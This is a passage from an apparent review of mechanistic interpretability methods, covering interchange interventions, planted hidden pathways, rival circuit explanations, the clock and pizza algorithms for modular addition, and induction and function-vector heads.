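u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
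u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B activation should change the answer to A.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
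|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce class A, but the first does so entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. Moving the first edit's activation to the nearest mixture of class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), reduces the total to 0, and the answer is no longer A.

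An edit can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the first edit, a signal of 0.8 is enough to make the network answer C, whereas an unedited run never answers C at a signal below 1. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would miss this effect.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The activity of $u_3$ undermines the claim that the network normally recognises class A this way, but not the claim that adding this vector can make the network answer A. Even a change that doesn't affect a layer's output can mislead a researcher studying the layer's individual weights.

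Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence. While training DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, they added a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. A small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence, and the researchers say it can't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

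### Planting pathways in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. To address this, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B in their preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

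Each planted unit adds up its inputs in some direction *u* and activates only above a threshold *b*:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

The vector $\tilde{x}$ is the input to an MLP at the final token. Liu and Chen set *b* above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, so the planted units stay inactive on those prompts and the model behaves as before. After each intervention, they could repeat it with the planted units switched off. If the predicted answer disappeared, the intervention had succeeded through the planted units rather than the model's own mechanism.

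The pathways differed in where the units sent their output. Some wrote directly to the residual stream, some drove one existing neuron, and some drove 64 neurons. These three kinds were visible because individual neurons left their natural ranges. A fourth kind drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

A small distance between an edited activation and natural ones is poor evidence that an intervention worked through the model's natural mechanism. Liu and Chen scored distance measures by the probability that a random success through a wrong mechanism gets a higher value than a random genuine success, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, two common measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a local approximation of the natural region, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism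 successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A plausible reason is that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through the planted pathways, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger edit. Two other distance-based measures did better in some settings but were inconsistent.

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

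| Model | Gender, visible pathways | "Is" or "are", visible pathways | Gender, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 16.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 15.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 24.9 |

On the gender task, DAS mostly found the visible pathways instead of the model's own mechanism, so a high interchange intervention accuracy would not have been evidence about that mechanism. The figures don't measure how often hidden pathways arise naturally, because the researchers designed these to be easy to exploit. DAS relied less on the pathways in the task of choosing "is" or "are", which may be because the natural signal is stronger in that task.

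In GPT-2, the researchers largely corrected this by penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search. On the gender task, the pathways' share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the directions that carry the genuine signal from the search, at least 92% of its remaining successes with visible pathways still ran mainly through those pathways.

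### A test that clamps later neurons

Since distance at the edited site is a poor guide, Liu and Chen look at what happens downstream. Their test has three steps:

1. For each MLP neuron after the edited layer, record its range at the final token on ordinary runs that give the same answer as the edited run. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the effects of earlier clamping.
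3. Measure how much of the margin between the two answers disappears, and divide by the typical margin on ordinary runs.

In an invented example, the typical margin is 4 and the edited model's margin in favor of "she" is 5. Clamping activity to its normal ranges reduces the edited model's margin to 0.6. The score is (5 − 0.6)/4 = 1.1, so the decision depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. If the edit changes only directions that don't affect later layers, clamping makes no difference and the score is 0.

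For visible pathways, the test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. This is partly by design, because clamping units that write directly to the stream does almost the same thing as switching the planted pathway off. The test did much worse on the in-range pathways, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

Clamping each neuron to its own natural range can still leave unnatural combinations of activations, as the proof by Grant and colleagues shows. The clamp confines activations to a box, but the natural region usually fills only part of it. If two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but always add up to 1, the pair (1, 1) never occurs naturally, but clamping leaves it unchanged. Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activations before clamping. This raised the scores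 to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen, but the gender results stayed near chance in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57). Liu and Chen describe unnatural combinations of in-range values as an open problem.

### Unmodified models

An unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off, so interventions on it have to be judged by the clamping test instead of against a known answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1, and in Qwen none did. The GPT-2 tests included the indirect object task.

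The exceptions came from a restricted version of DAS, which Liu and Chen barred from using the main directions of variation and the direction ordinary DAS had found. With one or four main directions excluded, 30–32% of its successes on "is" or "are" in Qwen scored above 1, as did 12–14% of those on the gender task. All of these were edits at the final token that pushed naturally active neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because later layers may also respond to the clamping itself and inflate the score. In Pythia-6.9B, the same search with one direction excluded had 2,232 successes, none of which scored above 1. The genuine signal there probably spans more directions than the search excluded.

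The low rates are only limited evidence against wrong-mechanism successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a hidden route through attention.

These results do not settle the dispute over GPT-2's layer 8 MLP either. Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect fewer illusions. The disputed direction is in the activations of that MLP's neurons, and it affects the answer by changing where the name mover heads attend.

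For head 9.9, copying the whole output from a sentence about Alice is safer than searching for a direction, because the head produces that vector on an ordinary prompt. The later layers still receive an unusual mixture, with Alice coming from head 9.9 and Mary from the other name movers. A researcher can check whether the patch works through the model's natural mechanism by also running the original sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary". If it does, the later heads and MLPs that carry the patch's effect should also be the ones that favour Alice on the rewritten sentence.

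## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a patch on head 9.9 works through the same later heads as a real change of name, more than one account of the head may predict that result. An explanation is unique if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this property identifiability, a term from statistics. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

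Uniqueness can fail in three ways:

- **Several circuits:** different sets of components each reproduce the behaviour when run alone.
- **Several algorithms:** the activations of one circuit fit different sequences of operations.
- **Several placements:** one algorithm fits different groups of neurons in the same network.

### One small circuit, three accounts

Take an invented network that decides whether exactly one of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has two neurons, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a + b - 1)$. It calculates $h_1 - 2h_2$ and answers "true" if the result is above 0.5. Three accounts fit its behaviour:

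- **Account 1:** $h_1$ holds "at least one bit is 1" and $h_2$ holds "both are 1". The answer is true if the first holds and the second doesn't.
- **Account 2:** the neurons hold the same two facts, but the answer is true if the facts differ.
- **Account 3:** $h_1$ already holds the answer, with 1 meaning true and 0 or 2 meaning false. The last step copies it.

All three predict the right answer on every input. Swaps from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) separate them:

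| Swapped neuron | $(h_1, h_2)$ after the swap | Network | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (2, 0) | True | True | True | False |
| $h_2$ | (0, 1) | False | False | True | False |

Only account 1 passes both tests. But the swap that rules out account 2 creates a contradictory state that no input produces, in which both bits are 1 and neither bit is 1. Accounts 1 and 2 agree on every state the network reaches without intervention, so a researcher who only wants to know how the network normally works has little reason to prefer one over the other.

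### Counting rivals in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could run every possible sub-network by itself. They found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per sub-network.

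They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its variables. They tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that such a network could follow. Both fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they did so in 159 different placements of their variables on neurons.

The 159 placements are the stronger evidence because they passed intervention tests. The 85 circuits only had to give the right answers when run alone, and an incomplete circuit can do that, as the max network showed. The gate readings only had to match activations on ordinary inputs, so some of them could be accounts that would fail a swap test, like account 3 above.

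As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

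These tasks have only two binary inputs, so rival explanations can differ on only four cases. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

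### The clock and the pizza

Rivals can also turn up after an explanation has gained wide acceptance. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock (10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock. To add *a* and *b* modulo *p*, the network does the following:

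1. It represents each number as a point on a circle, $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number *k*.
2. It multiplies coordinates of the two points to obtain $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, which adds the angles.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a logit that is highest when *c* matches the combined angle.

Zhong and colleagues trained a similar transformer whose attention was constant, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. It still learned the task and still placed the numbers on circles. But it averaged the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the slice in which the midpoint falls. They call this the pizza algorithm. For a single circle, the two algorithms predict these logits:

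$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, three sums that equal 8 illustrate the difference:

| Sum | Logit of 8, clock | Logit of 8, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. A pizza network needs several circles with different values of *k* to cover such cases. The constant-attention model had 32.8% accuracy when only one circle was kept and 91.4% when three were kept.

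Zhong and colleagues could not tell the algorithms apart by accuracy or by the circular embeddings, so they distinguished them with two other measurements. The first, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the logit depends mainly on the difference, as it should under the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention model and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

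The second test compares how a logit responds to tiny changes in each of the two embeddings. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the two responses should be the same, whereas multiplication makes the response to one input depend on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 99.37% for the constant-attention model and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

These results refuted the generalisation that networks of this kind add by the clock algorithm, though they did not refute the clock account of the ordinary model. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm, and others ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

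Later work disputes how much the two kinds of network differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as implementing approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. In both, each cluster of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and the clusters' combined outputs single out one answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that the networks compute the same geometric map, from pairs of angles to a single angle, through different intermediate steps.

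Both descriptions can be right, because they differ in detail. Either algorithm can be described as combining angles, but it would be false to say that the pizza network multiplies the coordinates. Whether two explanations are rivals therefore depends on how specific the claim is.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Zhong and colleagues could separate the two algorithms because each made a fixed prediction about measurable quantities. A search for an alignment has more freedom, since it can choose how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unlimited freedom the search always succeeds. Their theorem has five premises:

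1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer preserves everything about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
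5. The network solves the task.

It follows that, for any algorithm that solves the task, some reversible translation of the activations gives perfect results on every interchange intervention.

Suppose someone claims that the network computes the sum *a* + *b* + *c* by adding *b* and *c* first. On 2 + 3 + 4, the translation can recover the whole input from the activations (premise 2), calculate that *b* + *c* is 7, and store the 7 in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. The experimenter replaces the 7 with the 6 from 6 + 5 + 1, so the predicted answer is 8. The translation can then convert the edited coordinates back into activations that make the network output 8 (premise 3). Because the translation itself performs the addition, the same construction would also support the claim that the network computes *a* + *b* first.

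The premises seem reasonable for language models, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second premise almost always holds for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores numerical rounding. But the theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, and a researcher would still have to find it from limited data.

The paper's experiments show that this is often feasible. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which aligned an untrained network with the two-comparison algorithm at over 80% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the task of deciding whether two pairs of items agree. Guessing would score about 50% if the task's two answers were equally common.

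They also used the indirect object task, with an algorithm whose only variable records the order of the names. They found near-perfect alignments for randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models also fitted the algorithm after training, although they never learned the task. The theorem's fifth premise fails in these cases, so the evidence for them is purely experimental. Flexible searches can still fail, as one did for an algorithm that had to carry the whole first item. That algorithm scored only about 50%, apparently because the translating network was too small.

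One reply is to allow only linear translations. With this restriction, IIA in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy during training, and approached 100% only at the end. This looks like how a real test should behave, but the restriction assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that neuroscientists have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too restrictive. It also notes that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, which gives the restriction some practical support. But linear searches can also succeed too easily. One found an effective direction in GPT-2's MLP even after random matrices had replaced the MLP's weights, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw linear maps score above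 the model's own accuracy.

Another reply is to require the translation to work on new inputs. The successful translations worked on held-out prompts that reused names from the training set, but IIA was low when the prompts contained only unfamiliar names. A held-out test therefore needs new values for the inputs that determine the variable, as well as new sentences. It also needs a positive control, such as a model known to use the algorithm, because a test that rejects translations for every model can't distinguish a real alignment from a memorised one. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would provide a negative control.

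Restricting the map and testing it on new values together address most of the practical concern, though neither proves that no other algorithm would pass. The theorem matters less when researchers choose the component in advance and swap its whole output, as in the proposed test of head 9.9 with a sentence about Alice. They don't fit a map in that case, so the map can't supply the computation they attribute to the model.

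### What a finite experiment can certify

A researcher facing several rivals needs to know whether more trials would help. He and colleagues answer this with a quantity they call the information distance, $D^*$. It measures how much an average trial, under the best choice of interventions, tells the true mechanism apart from the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. To certify a claim with an error rate of at most α, an experiment that is sure to reach a verdict needs, on average,

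$$\text{number of trials} \;\geq\; \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

If $D^*$ is 0.01 and α is 5%, about 300 trials are needed. If $D^*$ is 0, some rival predicts the same results for every available intervention, so no number of trials can rule it out. He and colleagues give the example of two small networks, one with feedback and one without, that have identical input-output behaviour at a given delay. Behavioural trials can't distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

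The amount of testing needed also depends on the logical form of the claim. One successful example shows that some set of at most three heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every single head and every pair. A study by He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A set counted as enough if transplanting its outputs at the last token transferred the answer more often than a chosen threshold. They used seven thresholds, from 50% to 98%.

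Of 223 claims that "at most *k* heads are enough", 220 were certified, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no single head was enough took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Where the upper and lower bounds met, they gave the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling capital cities at the 90% threshold, that size was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models answered almost perfectly.

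In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set for the indirect object task at the same threshold has three heads. Five models with the same architecture but different random seeds each need only two, and in each model only one of the 10,296 possible pairs works. So the multiplicity that Méloux and colleagues found doesn't appear in every comparison. But the set is unique only as the smallest one at a chosen threshold. In one of these models, the size of the smallest set at a 95% threshold changed from two to three and back during training, while accuracy barely changed. Finding a unique set of heads also doesn't show what each head does.

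In the same study, He and colleagues certified that, in five models, removing some direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They conclude that refusals "depend on one direction". The experiment supports this conclusion if it means that removing one direction is enough. But it doesn't show that no other direction would work as well, which would require testing other directions.

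### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If researchers can't settle which algorithm a model uses, they may still be able to tell whether two models use the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test has three steps:

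1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Repeat many times. The score is 1 if each model is closer to its own variant only half the time, and 0 if it always is.

The researchers calibrated the test on transformers built to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted duplicates, and the researchers made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, while a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two different algorithms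 are.

On the indirect object task, scores between models in the same family averaged 0.92 for one of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.73 for the other, compared with 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. There were exceptions, such as a higher score between GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

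A high score could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it doesn't show which of the rival accounts of either model is correct. The test also starts from a known circuit. If several circuits fit the behaviour, the components that the variants may alter depend on which circuit researchers choose, and a wrong choice could change the algorithm as well.

### Does non-uniqueness defeat the claim?

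Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, for instance if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for a tool, but "head 9.9 copies the name" is a claim about what the head does, so it matters whether another explanation that passes the same tests is incompatible with it.

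Finding several circuits that perform the same function usually undermines only the claim that one of them is the sole mechanism. For example, heads 9.6 and 10.0 also appear to copy names, and the backup heads can do so after an ablation. This is consistent with the claim that head 9.9 copies names, but not with the claim that it is the only mechanism that does.

Claims that place the same function in different components are often compatible. If a network has a multiplier that sends its product along a wire, the product is present at both components, so both carry it. But only the multiplier computes the product, so the claim that the wire computes it is a real rival to the claim that the multiplier does.

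The problem is more serious when several algorithms could explain the same component's results. If copying a name and relaying a finished answer both predicted every result, the evidence wouldn't support calling head 9.9 "a copier", let alone "the copier". The researcher would have to claim only what both explanations imply, such as that the head's output raises Mary's logit, or run the experiment that fixes the head's attention and changes the name it reads.

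Joshi and colleagues' definition of identifiability generalizes this rule. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is the same for every hypothesis in the class and differs between classes. By the same reasoning, rival explanations, however many there are, don't undermine a functional claim if they all agree with what it asserts.

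## Scope, specificity and sampling error

Even if every remaining account of head 9.9 implies that it copies names on sentences made from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, the general statement "head 9.9 copies names" could still be misleading. The head may do something else on other text, copying may be a minor part of what it does, or its measured effect may depend on which prompts the researcher sampled.

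### Whether the role holds on other prompts

A head can keep its role on new prompts even if the circuit around it stops working. In this sentence, both names occur twice:

> When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to

Discarding the repeated name no longer leaves only Mary. If the model lost its preference for Mary in this case, head 9.9 might still be raising the logit of whichever name it attends to. To check whether it is, a researcher has to record the head's attention and its contribution to each name's logit, as well as the model's final preference.

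Miller and colleagues found that, even within the original templates, the circuit's faithfulness score depends on the order of the two names.

Rewording the prompts is a broader test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) paraphrased prompts for the indirect object task and for a task that involves predicting a later year, then repeated an automated search for circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap averaged 0.799, and the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 15% of prompts.

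These averages combine two tasks and three models, so they don't give a separate result for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. A high overlap means that the search repeatedly selected similar connections, but not that each head did the same thing on the reworded prompts.

### Double dissociation

A researcher who ablates a head and finds that one behaviour gets worse should also test other behaviours. If only the first gets worse, the result is a single dissociation. It suggests that the head is specific to that behaviour, but the behaviour might just be more fragile than the others. Psychologists who study brain injuries have the same problem, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs the first behaviour more and damage to another part impairs the second more.

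The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for two tasks.

| Ablated | Copying a name | Continuing a number sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 90 |
| Head A | 60 | 88 |
| Head B | 93 | 55 |
| Random head from the same layer | 94 | 89 |

The rows for heads A and B together show that the two heads contribute differently. Head A's row alone could be explained by general damage, if copying names is the more fragile task. But general damage would then hurt copying names more whichever head was ablated, and ablating head B hurts the other task more.

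The pattern doesn't show what operation either head performs. Head A might move the name, or it might only signal that a name is needed. It might also be essential for a third task that nobody tested.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, show how a narrow finding can grow into a general claim. Researchers usually identify them by their attention. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a model *N* = 1,000 tokens followed by an exact repetition, and score each head by

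$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

As before, $A_{ij}$ is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*. The current token is at position *N* + *k*. Position *k* + 1 comes just after that token's first appearance, so it holds the token that will come next if the pattern repeats. A score of 1 means that the head always attends to position *k* + 1, but the score doesn't depend on what the head writes.

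*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition of an induction head. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and must also raise that token's logit.

Even heads that meet both conditions can perform other functions. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that also attends to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another helps to classify short phrases. When each line contained, for example, a month and an animal followed by a label, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Meeting the definition, which is based on repeated random tokens, therefore doesn't determine what a head mostly does on ordinary text.

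Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They had several kinds of evidence:

- **Timing:** in models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, in the same period in which induction heads formed.
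- **Architecture:** one-layer models normally form no induction heads and learn little in context. When the researchers let each head's keys include information about the previous token, which makes induction possible in one layer, these models improved too.
- **Ablation:** in small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

They also rated the strength of their evidence for each kind of model:

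| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The ratings fall from left to right mainly because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models. The timing in those models could have another explanation. A model might learn at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that also improve its predictions.

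### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Many readers took the result to be about few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that interpretation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, from which researchers extract transferable task states.

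To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much this favoured the right answer. The top 2% of heads on this measure and the top 2% of induction heads had no head in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others.

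But heads' induction scores and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a first experiment, ablating the highest-scoring induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, but the damage could have come from removing heads that also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. They concluded that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

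This conclusion doesn't contradict the ablations in Olsson and colleagues' small models, because the two teams measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more on the other measure, so the results form a double dissociation, though it isn't equally clear at every model size. The difference between the two ablations' effects on the loss measure shrank as models grew, and in the smallest models neither ablation affected that measure much more than removing random heads did.

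A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that fell as their function-vector scores rose. Calling such a head an induction head could be right at one checkpoint and wrong at a later one.

The importance of induction heads also varies between models of similar size. Bajaj and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. They gave each model 500 words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the word that had originally followed it. The table shows this probability for the instruction-tuned models.

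| Model | 1 induction head ablated | 100 induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Gemma | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama | 0.07% | 0.06% |

Llama barely changed, but it had shown little tendency to continue the sequence before the ablation, so there was little behaviour to remove. Ablating random heads as a control unexpectedly raised the probability of continuing the sequence in every model except the base version of Gemma, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against it. Comparing an ablation only with the intact model would miss this effect.

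### Selection criteria that disagree

Two researchers can study "induction heads" in the same model and mean different heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares two scores based on attention. After a sequence such as A, B, …, A, one measures attention to the earlier A, and the other measures attention to B, as in Olsson and colleagues' definition. The two scores gave the same classification for 86.9% of heads.

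High overall agreement is easy to reach when most heads belong to neither group. For example, 35–63% of the heads attend mainly to the start of the text. Only 100 of the 1,088 heads show the pattern in Olsson and colleagues' definition. If the agreement figure covers the same heads, the two classifications disagree on about 143 of them, more than the number of induction heads.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared criteria that differ much more. They gave 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a task that requires completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They ranked every head in five ways:

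- **Patching effect:** how much the head's output helps to restore the right answer in a corrupted prompt.
- **Concept:** how consistently the head's output represents the abstract pattern when the symbols and question format change.
- **Brain:** how closely similarities between the head's outputs match similarities between brain recordings of people doing the task.
- **Repetition:** how closely the head's attention resembles that of a group of heads that attend to repeated symbols.
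- **Novelty:** how closely the head's attention resembles that of a group of heads that attend to the symbol that occurs only once.

They then removed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
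|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty | 0.3 at most | not given |

The top row has a built-in advantage because its ranking selects heads for their effect on the same task. Brain scores and patching effects were almost uncorrelated (the average correlation was 0.017), so a head's resemblance to brain activity is a very poor predictor of how much the model's answer depends on it.

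The novelty heads illustrate the risk of inferring a role from an attention pattern. Removing them usually harmed task performance less than removing random heads did, even though they attend to the most distinctive symbol, which people also tend to look at. Pinier and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight further tasks, in case these heads served another purpose. Removing them did less damage than the typical random removal on seven tasks, and the damage was within the random range on the eighth.

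Removing 800 random heads from the same model lowered its typical accuracy from 71.5% to below 50%. A random set this large will usually include some heads the model needs for the task, whereas the novelty ranking seems to select mostly dispensable ones.

### How much effects vary between prompts

Even with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed criterion, a different sample from that set might produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect.

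The average can still be reliable despite this variation, because its standard error over *n* prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the average gives a standard error of 5% of the average. But many circuit searches replace exact patching with a faster gradient-based approximation. With that approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect, so 100 prompts would give a standard error of more than 10% of the average. The search then keeps or discards each connection, so a small error near the cut-off can change the circuit.

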